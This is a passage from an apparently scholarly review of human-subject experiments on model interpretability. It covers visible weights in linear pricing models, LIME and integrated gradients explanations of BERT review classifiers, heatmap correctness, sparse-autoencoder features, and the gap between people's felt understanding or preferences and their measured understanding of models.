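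If information overload kept people from noticing the extra bathrooms, those who saw eight weights should have been the least likely to notice them, because they had the most on the screen. But in both experiments they gave apartment 12 a lower price than people who saw two weights. Overload could still have played a part if they trusted the model less in general, and they did deviate most from its predictions on the ordinary apartments. The researchers suspect that the negative weight on the total number of rooms, one of the eight, confused participants or seemed wrong to them.

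Experiment 4 could not settle this because it had no eight-feature model. The researchers left that model out because the number of features had not seemed to matter much for correcting mistakes. Results in their appendix give some reason to doubt that, since the number of features affected deviation for apartment 12 in experiment 2 (p = 0.045) and more clearly in experiment 3 (p = 0.001).

The researchers also cite the poor results with eight visible weights as support for the overload explanation. Participants who saw eight weights had the largest simulation errors, deviations and errors against the sale price in experiments 1 and 2. The researchers looked for this pattern only after experiment 4, and it concerns ordinary apartments, which had nothing unusual to overlook. They also say the differences in price error are small, at most $16,000 in experiment 1, or about 1% of the average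 price.

The warning's effect is compatible with other explanations too. The warning told participants that the apartment was odd and asked them to take that into account, so it would probably have lowered their estimates whatever had kept them high. One possibility is that participants treated the visible sum as a justification for the model's price. The instructions explained that each bathroom "is worth $350,000", so a participant could see where most of the $1.5 million came from and accept it. This would explain why participants corrected the model with two weights less than the one with eight, since a short sum is easier to follow. It would also fit experiment 3, where people had already committed to a price of their own. It fits the results for ordinary apartments in experiments 1 and 2 less well, because seeing the sum did not make people follow the model more closely there.

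If overload is the explanation, participants missed the third bathroom, whereas if they found the sum convincing, they saw the bathroom and thought it was worth the money. The researchers did not ask participants what they had noticed or track where they looked, and they acknowledge that their data do not show how people reached their estimates.

In three of the four apartment experiments, people corrected a particular mistake less when they saw the weights. The cause is still uncertain, and the fourth experiment shows that the effect can disappear when people form their own opinion first. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) nevertheless cites the experiments, among other work, for the general claim that information overload from transparent systems impairs people's ability to detect and correct errors.

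### Hiding the weights is not the same as using a deep network

The black box in these experiments was the same linear model with its weights hidden, and no participant used a deep network. The results therefore show the effect of revealing the weights, not of replacing one model with another.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately used a linear model as the black box. A deep network would have differed from the visible linear model in accuracy and number of features as well as in visibility, and they could not have told which difference mattered. They add that the black box was meant to represent models of any complexity, including deep networks, because participants had no reason to think it was linear.

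That argument covers what participants believed about the model but not how the model behaved. The hidden two-feature model always added $1,000 per square foot, so participants could learn a good deal about it from ten examples. A deep network's predictions may follow a less regular pattern, so people might simulate it less accurately than these black boxes. But a network trained on enough apartments with spare bathrooms might have priced apartment 12 sensibly, leaving no mistake to correct. It would presumably make other mistakes, which nobody could find by reading its weights.

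The researchers found the linear model's mistake by looking at its weights. They saw the large weight for bathrooms, realised that the model would overvalue an apartment with too many of them, and built apartment 12 to exploit this. They write that such an analysis would have been harder with a black box. The visible weights helped these specialists, who were looking for a fault in the model, but did not help the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another. A hospital might reasonably conclude that the people who approve a scoring system need to see its points more than the nurse who uses it at the bedside does.

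Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the weights until they request them. Experiments 3 and 4 give some support to the first two suggestions. No participant in these experiments could reveal the weights on request.

The results may not carry over to other settings. The participants were members of the public, paid between $1.00 and $2.50, and none used the model for more than one short session. A doctor who has used the same score for years would know its weak points from experience. The research covered only house prices and one type of model. The evidence about mistakes comes from three apartments, all overpriced for the same reason, so it does not show whether people would miss an underpriced apartment or an error with a less visible cause. The researchers mention most of these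 limits and add that participants may have distrusted the two-feature model because it ignored six features they could see.

### Later studies

It is unclear whether anyone outside the original group has repeated the experiments. The closest later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), asked 280 people to forecast demand for bikes. They could choose whether to rely on a model. Its workings were either hidden or shown as plots of each feature's effect. Of the participants who chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 50, and some could use them freely.

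The average error was 109 with the visible model and 116 with the hidden one. Participants varied so much that this gap could easily be chance, although visible models had the lower error at all three levels of freedom. The study had no planted mistakes like apartment 12, so it measures forecasting in general and does not contradict the earlier finding. Still, it is a reason not to assume that visible weights always make decisions worse.

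More of the evidence on accepting wrong advice comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied more than 1,500 people and found that explaining each recommendation made people more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. But it also describes an experiment in which people given a lot of information did no better or worse at their task than people given little.

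In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged a severely biased model. Some saw extra material about its training data and overall accuracy, none of which revealed how the model worked or whether it was fair. Those who saw more of this material trusted the model more and were less likely to notice the bias or say that they needed more information.

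As in the apartment experiments, adding information made people worse at noticing a fault. But they were also more satisfied with what they had been told, which is unlikely if they felt overloaded. The extra material seems to have reassured them, which fits better with the idea that a visible sum persuades people than with the idea that it distracts them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the useless material included no weights, whereas the weights in the apartment experiments described the model exactly.

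## Understanding a deep network through explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could show a whole model on the screen because it had only two or eight weights. A deep network of realistic size has far too many for that. A network with 5 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each needs 1,006,000 multiplications. At five seconds each, a person working nonstop would take about 58 days to do them.

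Developers offer people post-hoc explanations of a deep network instead of its weights, so an experiment on how well people understand the network usually tests the network and the explanation together. Participants may fail because the network behaves irregularly, because the explanation describes it badly, or because they cannot use a good explanation. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which of these caused the failure.

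### Attributions and imitating models

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. When the input is text, the features are usually words, and the numbers appear as highlights of different strengths.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words from a review, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a sparse linear model to those outputs and uses the model's weights as the explanation. Integrated gradients starts from a reference input, such as an empty text, and changes it into the real input in many small steps. For each feature, it adds up how strongly the output responds to that feature at each step.

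In the small stroke network described earlier, the total is 3 for the 78-year-old with hypertension and an earlier stroke, and −1 for a patient with none of the three items. Integrated gradients divide this difference of 4 into 1 for hypertension, 1 for age and 2 for the earlier stroke, the same points as in CHADS₂. But without hypertension the patient's total would fall by 2, so anyone who used the attribution to predict that change would be wrong. The network counts hypertension and age only in combination, and the method splits their joint effect equally. For the 70-year-old with hypertension and an earlier stroke, the attribution for hypertension is 0 because the patient is too young for the combination to count.

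An imitating model describes the network's behaviour on all inputs at once. Its developers collect the network's predictions for many cases and train a simpler model to reproduce them. For the stroke network, the linear model that comes closest (in squared error) over all eight combinations of the three inputs is

total = H + A + 2S − 1.5

This model agrees with the network's yes-or-no prediction for all eight kinds of patient, but its totals are off by 0.5 every time. It also adds 1 for hypertension at any age, whereas the network adds 2 at age 78 and nothing at 70. An imitating model can therefore match every prediction and still be wrong about the effect of a change.

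### Predicting the network's output

Hase and Bansal designed the experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to isolate the effect of explanations. They tested students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 answers in 39 sessions. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 50 units, used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

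In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. For the what-if questions, participants saw an input, the network's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the network's output for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers included equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

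Before they saw any explanations, participants were right 71% of the time about the income network and 63% of the time about the film reviews. Explanations changed these scores by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that makes the same prediction very likely) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
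| Decision boundary (a series of edits that reverses the prediction) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the gain from LIME on the income records is statistically significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by task instead, prototypes raised accuracy on what-if questions by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). They made 20 comparisons across the two groupings, so one p-value below 0.05 would be unsurprising even if no explanation worked, and neither result would remain significant after the kind of correction that Slack and colleagues used. The groups were also so small that most of the estimates could be off by 9 or 10 points in either direction, which could hide real benefits.

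One film review shows how a local explanation can fail. The network classified the original sentence as positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. LIME's explanation included all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91. A participant who read these weights correctly would have expected the prediction to stay positive. With explanations, participants answered correctly only 7 out of 13 times.

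Participants in this experiment could study only examples the researchers had chosen, but in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let people try their own inputs. They hired 173 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to work with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify these reviews correctly only about 60% of the time. One model, a logistic regression with a weight for each word, classified 87.8% of reviews correctly. The other, a deep network for text called BERT that Google released in 2018, classified 89.8% correctly.

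For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed the model's prediction, then edited the text to make the model less confident in that prediction. They had up to three minutes for the task, and the screen showed the new prediction and confidence after each edit. On the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw highlights from an explanation after guessing. The 10 test reviews, one after every two training reviews, had no highlights. Participants made about 7.5 edits to each review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

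| Model and explanation in training | Correct guesses | Confidence removed in test (points) | Predictions reversed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
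| BERT, the same weights and a word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. The largest gain, 3.4 points, came from the weights of the linear imitation, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 8.8. Someone who ignored the model and judged the reviews with the usual 60% accuracy would match either model about 58% of the time, if people and models make mistakes independently. Most groups matched the model slightly less often than that, so they probably learned little that helped them predict it.

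The two groups without explanations allow a rare comparison between a linear model and a deep network with the weights of both hidden. Participants guessed BERT's predictions correctly slightly more often than the linear model's, but the four-point gap may be chance (p = 0.12 in a rough test that treats every guess as independent). The result suggests that linearity helps people very little when they have to learn a model from examples.

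Seeing the linear model's weights during training did not help much either. The model has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, and its prediction depends on the sum over a whole review, which nobody can work out from highlights. The experiment therefore supports Lipton's objection, but it provides little evidence about scoring systems, which are much shorter.

### Changing the network's output

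Editing a review to make the model less confident requires less knowledge than predicting its output. A participant who has learned that one word counts towards "fake" can lower the model's confidence by removing it, without knowing what the other words add up to. Arora and colleagues did not allow edits that changed the guest's reported experience. For example, participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff.

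The linear model's weights helped participants a great deal while they were visible. On training reviews, participants shown the weights lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for the group without an explanation. On test reviews, where the highlights were removed, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. The paper's text describes this difference as statistically significant at the 5% level, but its table of estimates gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 and marks the result as significant only at 10%. The weights also made almost no difference to how often participants reversed the prediction in the test. Participants may have remembered a little of what the highlights showed, but this experiment is not enough to be sure.

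Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped participants with BERT on the test reviews, but a linear model trained to imitate BERT did. The researchers collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews, had BERT classify them and trained the linear model on the results. It matched BERT's prediction for 88.2% of these reviews. Participants who saw its weights as highlights lowered BERT's confidence by 14.9 points in the test, although their advantage over the group without explanations could still be due to chance. Another group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class. They lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points and reversed 31.6% of its predictions, both clear improvements.

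A linear model was more useful than two methods designed to explain BERT's individual predictions, even though it disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight. This is probably because a linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so participants could remember the weight and use it on the next review. A LIME explanation applies only to the review it came from. The word list made the general pattern even easier to learn, and about one in five edits used a word from it.

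Participants followed LIME's highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time, more often than with any other explanation. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by the other two methods.

The table does not show that BERT is easier to manipulate than the linear model. Participants working with the linear model never received a list of its most important words, which might have helped them just as much. Changes in confidence may also not be comparable between the two models. Without explanations, participants reversed the linear model's prediction slightly more often than BERT's but lowered its confidence less, as one would expect if the linear model started out less confident.

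Participants given the word list reversed BERT's predictions far more often than the group without explanations, yet they guessed those predictions correctly only 55.7% of the time. Success at manipulation therefore doesn't imply success at forward simulation. Somebody with this level of understanding could slip a fake review past a filter but couldn't reliably predict which reviews the filter will reject.

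### Direct comparisons of simple and complex models

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) also compared a linear model with BERT on hotel reviews, but they asked whether explanations teach people to spot fake reviews themselves. The linear model was 86.3% accurate and BERT was 90.9% accurate.

In their first experiment, with 480 people, short tutorials based on the linear model raised accuracy to only about 60%. A second experiment, also with 480 people, gave everyone a tutorial and added help during the task. Highlighting important words in green for "genuine" and red for "fake" brought accuracy above 70%, but highlights in a single colour did not clearly help. In the third experiment, people did better with tutorials and highlights from the linear model than with those from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate.

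Part of BERT's disadvantage may come from the colours of its highlights. Lai and colleagues explained BERT in two ways, with LIME and with its attention values, which are numbers inside the network that determine how much it draws on each word. Attention values are never negative, so their highlights had only one colour, the format that had failed in the second experiment. LIME's highlights had two colours and worked better. Lai and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that explanations of deep networks are less consistent than those of linear models, which fits the success of Arora and colleagues' word list.

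People can improve at the task without understanding the model. A participant who sees mostly red words can answer "fake" without knowing how the model combines them. Participants may also not understand why a word suggests that a review is fake. "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review in these data because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of describing particular places. In a smaller study before the experiments, all 12 participants who had learned from selected examples were confused about why certain words counted as genuine or fake. They had seen the linear model's weights for those words, but not the reasons for the weights.

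*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) made a broader comparison, outside text analysis, and found no advantage for simple models. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real estate group used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model, which was either a linear regression shown with its formula or a decision tree shown with its diagram. The black box came with SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features, in half of the cases or slightly more. All participants also saw which features were most important to the model overall.

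On average, people predicted the outputs of interpretable models no better than those of black boxes. They scored best with a black box in both fields, with SHAP for houses and without it for students. They did relatively badly with the linear formula. In education, 41 of the 77 people who used it rated it as confusing, compared with 14 of the 69 who had the black box without SHAP. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded participants and that a formula describing the whole model doesn't help people much in predicting a single case.

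This is weak evidence about deep networks, because the black boxes were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. It is also weak evidence that the models were equally easy to predict. Participants predicted only one output for each model, and all the cases in each field came from four profiles, so a few easy or difficult profiles could have decided the result. Teachers may also have been able to predict any of the models without reading a formula, by recognising which students were likely to fail, because the models were right more than 80% of the time.

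The linear models were not scoring systems either. The one for students was a ridge regression, which normally keeps every feature. The experiment does show that printing a formula next to a case is not enough to make a linear model easier to predict than a black box, even for people who know the field.

### When the explanation is only partly right

These studies compared explanations without knowing exactly how well each one described its model. Comparing existing methods is also difficult because they differ in appearance as well as accuracy. For example, Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the outputs of image classifiers from several kinds of heatmap. They found no clear link between participants' success and the scores usually computed to measure a heatmap's correctness.

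Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this problem by inventing both the data and the classifier. They generated wavy lines of 200 points and added a peak or valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. The "AI" put every line with an added peak in class A and every line with an added valley in class B. Because the lines had other peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap marked its place but not its class, so participants also had to look at the line underneath to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

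The researchers randomly assigned 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to see heatmaps that overlapped the right region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | Participants who named the pattern |
|---|---|---|
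| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When heatmaps were 70% correct, people's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and lowering heatmap correctness to 55% made little difference. The drop in people's accuracy between heatmaps that were 100% and 85% correct might be due to chance. Degrading the heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. With the two worst kinds of heatmap, no participant got more than 75% of predictions right.

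Surprisingly, only 23 of the 51 people given a perfect heatmap got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, although the rule was simple and the heatmap highlighted the right place every time. Of those 23, 12 described the pattern correctly, 9 gave a wrong pattern and 2 gave none. Some may have learned to respond to the shape under the coloured region without being able to describe it. Other participants in the experiment wrote only about the colours, not the line, so they may have misunderstood what a heatmap is for.

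Baer and colleagues did not use a trained network. They also had no group without a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a 70% heatmap is worse than none. They created errors by moving the highlighted region sideways as a block, whereas real attribution methods make other kinds of mistakes. Still, the result may help explain the earlier failures with LIME. An explanation may need to be quite accurate before it helps anyone predict a model, and even with an accurate one, the user still has to find the rule.

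### Recognising features inside a network

Much recent research looks inside the network instead of attributing its predictions to the inputs. A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the outputs of many hidden units as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope each entry, or internal feature, will respond to one thing that people can recognise.

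Researchers commonly find out what a unit or internal feature responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) does this for the units of image networks and crops each picture to the relevant part. It then uses another network, trained on images and text together, to find a suitable label. The process needs no human input, so it can cover every unit of a large network. But because the labels are based on the strongest responses, they may describe weaker ones badly.

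In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested with 16 people whether being able to name an internal feature is enough to predict its response. Participants looked at images that strongly activated one of two features and described what the images had in common. Most correctly named "branches" for one and "water" for the other. They then estimated how strongly the feature would respond to parts of other images. On average, their estimates correlated with the true values at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

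Participants found the second task harder and disagreed a good deal. The word "water" leaves it unclear whether wet sand counts, or whether a distant lake produces a weaker response than a close one. The feature did not respond at all to 6 of the 20 test images. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases, and the researchers noticed that those seven had described the feature in more detail. The figures are imprecise because the study covered so few people and only two internal features. Other features in the same dictionary may be much harder to name.

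Someone who can predict an internal feature perfectly still knows only one step of the network's calculation. In the small stroke network, a person might discover that hidden unit u responds to patients of 75 or over who have hypertension. If u is 0 for a patient, the network's predicted risk is either 27% or 73%, depending on the other hidden unit, v. To predict the output, the person also needs the value of v, the weights of both units and the constant. A large network has thousands of units in each of many layers, and the effect of one unit often depends on others.

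Some researchers have tried to make the whole calculation easier to follow by reducing the number of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies the idea behind sparse linear models to transformers, the kind of deep network used in current language models. The researchers forced most of the weights to zero during training. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task, and called what was left a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the network relied on it.

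The paper uses this result to support its claim that sparse weights improve interpretability, but circuit size is a proxy measure. The comparison shows that a sparse network contains less to read. It does not establish how many people could read a circuit correctly, or whether a circuit 16 times smaller is small enough. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), defines an interpretable weight by two checks and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights pass, far more than in an ordinary network. It counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. Explaining weights one at a time, like naming internal features, does not by itself explain a prediction, because a prediction depends on how the weights combine.

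## Believing one understands and being able to show it

Most of the experiments described so far compared participants' answers with a model's output. Researchers can also ask participants whether they understand the model, which takes seconds. According to Suh and colleagues, human studies of explanations often do little else.

The replies can measure felt understanding, trust or preference. Felt understanding is a person's own judgement of how well they understand a model. Trust is the expectation that the model will be reliable, and preference is a choice of one model or explanation over another. All three can differ from performance on a task. A doctor may trust CHADS₂ because a guideline recommends it, without knowing which risk factors add points. A nurse may feel that she understands the score and still get what-if questions about it wrong.

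### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how familiar things work. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

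People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One proposed reason is that people who can name a device's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that people can easily tell whether they know how to cook pasta, but find it hard to say what a complete explanation of a mechanism would include.

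A scoring system resembles a procedure, while a deep network is more like a mechanism. If the finding carries over, people will overrate their understanding of the network more than that of the scoring system, so comparing their ratings will understate the difference in how well they understand the two. This is only a prediction, but it is a reason not to settle the question by asking people to rate their own understanding.

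The wording of the question can also mislead. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a wireless speaker. The person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a nurse who agrees that she understands a score may mean only that she can fill it in.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who had seen explanations of a model. Forty people took part with a researcher present and 107 online. They played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest of 100 decision trees that used seven features. SHAP values determined the shading of each borrower's details.

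*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that participants consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding when they had to apply what they thought they knew. SHAP may lead people to overestimate their understanding because it explains one prediction at a time and leaves them to work out the model's general behaviour. A drop in ratings does not prove that the first rating was too high, since a hard test can also make people underestimate their understanding. Researchers have to compare the ratings with the test scores to tell the difference.

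### An admissions model with visible workings

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured both how well people believed they understood an algorithm and how well they could show that understanding. Their linear model used 15 attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The 199 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, mostly had little knowledge of algorithms.

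Four groups each used a different interface. Two interfaces were static and showed example applicants, while the other two let participants change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision. One interface of each kind also included a bar chart showing how the model added up the weighted attributes. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Each participant answered 12 questions, which covered forward simulation, what-if scenarios and the effects of single attributes. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, so the researchers hid the names of three attributes and asked what raising each one would do. Participants also rated their understanding and trust on seven-point scales.

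| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Felt understanding | Trust | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 8 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 12 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that showing the workings improved people's answers but not how well they felt they understood, while interaction improved both. They report a gain of 1.09 correct answers from visible workings, which matches the group averages only if the baseline combined the static interface without workings and the control group. When the interfaces compared differ only in whether they show the workings, the gain was 0.8 answers for the static interface and 0.6 for the interactive one. A rough calculation from the printed standard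 errors suggests that this smaller gain is still unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.03). People's ratings of their own understanding rose by less than 0.1 points.

The ratings were somewhat informative, since they put the five groups in the same order as the quiz did. But a researcher who had collected only ratings would have concluded that showing people the model's workings made no difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the model was, so they learned more without feeling that they had.

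In the two groups that had the least information, people who described themselves as technically literate rated their understanding of the model higher but did no better on the quiz. People with a degree did better on the quiz but did not rate their understanding higher.

Trust did not clearly differ between any of the groups, and the participants' comments help explain why. One participant thought the algorithm was reliable but was uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and others wanted a person to consider them as individuals. Learning how the weights add up does not address those objections. Some participants were also suspicious because the names were hidden.

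*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) objects that Cheng and colleagues did not measure what participants would have guessed beforehand, and so cannot attribute the gains to the explanations. This is too strict, because random assignment makes the groups' prior knowledge similar on average. But the objection does apply to the absolute scores. The control group got 4.6 answers right without seeing the model do anything, so a score of 7.5 partly reflects guesswork and common sense.

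### Preferences and decisions

A high rating might still be useful if it predicted how well people work with a model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this with pictures of meals in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

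In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, a form of forward simulation. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them received the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI* | | |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| *Judging the meal* | | |
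| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions mostly preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who judged the meals mostly preferred explanations that showed the ingredients. Yet those who judged the meals corrected the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar plates. They did not feel that they understood one kind of explanation better than the other.

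Buçinca and colleagues suspect the difference comes from mental effort. People predicting the AI had to study the explanations, found the ingredients more demanding and preferred the plates. People judging meals could accept the recommendation without studying the explanations. Eleven other people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the plates.

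The experiment compared only two kinds of explanation, so it shows that preference and performance can diverge, but not how often they do. The plates had an advantage only when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not clearly differ. Participants were right 74% of the time with either kind of explanation, about as often as if they had accepted every recommendation.

These results also show a limit of forward simulation as a test. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, so a researcher who measured only prediction would have missed the difference in how often people caught the AI's mistakes.

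In the earlier experiments on linear models, people's opinions of a model also didn't match how they used it. Most of Dervovic and colleagues' respondents found neither model easier to use, although they did far better with the linearised one. They must often have noticed that they were stuck on the other. In the first apartment experiment, seeing the two weights made people slightly more confident in the model but no more inclined to follow it.

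### A placebo explanation

People may also feel better informed simply because they have received an explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, participants who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17 on a five-point scale) and felt they understood it better (3.84 against 3.67). No group received meaningless explanations, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the explanations' content.

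Medical researchers deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, did the same with explanations, but measured performance rather than satisfaction. They asked 796 people to compare pairs of models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. One model in each pair was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Participants had to say which would be more accurate on new listings, and the right answer was always the New York model because the researchers tested both on New York listings.

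For each model, participants saw its prediction and error for one listing and a bar chart of the features that mattered most. The bars showed the model's own weights for ridge and lasso regressions, and SHAP values for a black-box model. In the placebo group, the researchers picked the features and bar lengths at random. All the charts looked alike. The task used either 19 numerical features or those 19 plus eight more, some of them categorical, such as room type.

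| Correct choices | Placebo | Ridge regression | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 features | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| With 27 features | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

Overall, people who saw the real weights of a linear model chose no better than people who saw random bars. The placebo group probably chose the model with the smaller error on the screen, although the instructions had warned against this. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the group's results.

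The comparison between SHAP and the linear models is unfair because the New York model's lead in accuracy was larger for SHAP. With 19 features, the lead was 0.20 for SHAP but only about 0.01 for ridge and lasso, so participants shown the linear models had almost no difference to detect. With 27 features, the lead was about 0.36 for SHAP and 0.15 for ridge and lasso.

The ridge regression with 27 features is therefore the most informative case. The two models differed clearly, and people who saw the true weights were right less often than people who saw random ones. The weights may have distracted them from the errors, which were a better guide.

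The number of features on the chart, from 1 to 19, had no clear effect. Dinu and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the benefit of few features in the apartment experiments extends to other tasks. But a shorter chart does not make the model simpler, and participants did not have to predict the model's output.

### What preferences can establish

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied preferences directly, using solutions to a packing puzzle instead of predictive models. The puzzle is to fit items of different sizes into bins of limited capacity. Participants saw two equally good solutions side by side and said which they found easier to understand. The analysis covers 1,668 choices by 73 people.

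People preferred solutions that displayed the items and bins in order of size, came close to the obvious method of putting the largest items into the largest bins first, and had simple contents in each bin. These preferences matched the researchers' preregistered predictions. A one-standard-deviation difference in any of these properties changed the probability of choosing a solution by about 6 to 9 percentage points. Most people's choices were consistent with one another, so they were not answering at random.

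A preference study can thus show what people like and which properties their choices depend on, but not that they understand the solutions they choose. Sorting the display had the largest effect, though it doesn't change the solution. People would choose a sorted display whether it was easier to check or just looked tidier. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate interpretability from superficial preference, and suggest asking people to find errors or complete half-finished solutions. The same doubt would arise if people said they preferred whole-number weights to decimals.

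It is still worth asking people what they think of a model, because a score that doctors refuse to use helps nobody, even if they can add it up accurately. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which both experts and members of the public resisted algorithms that predicted better than people did. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people pay attention to a system and follow its advice. This is plausible, but their experiments could not show whether a high rating leads people to adopt a tool, because participants used whatever the researchers gave them.

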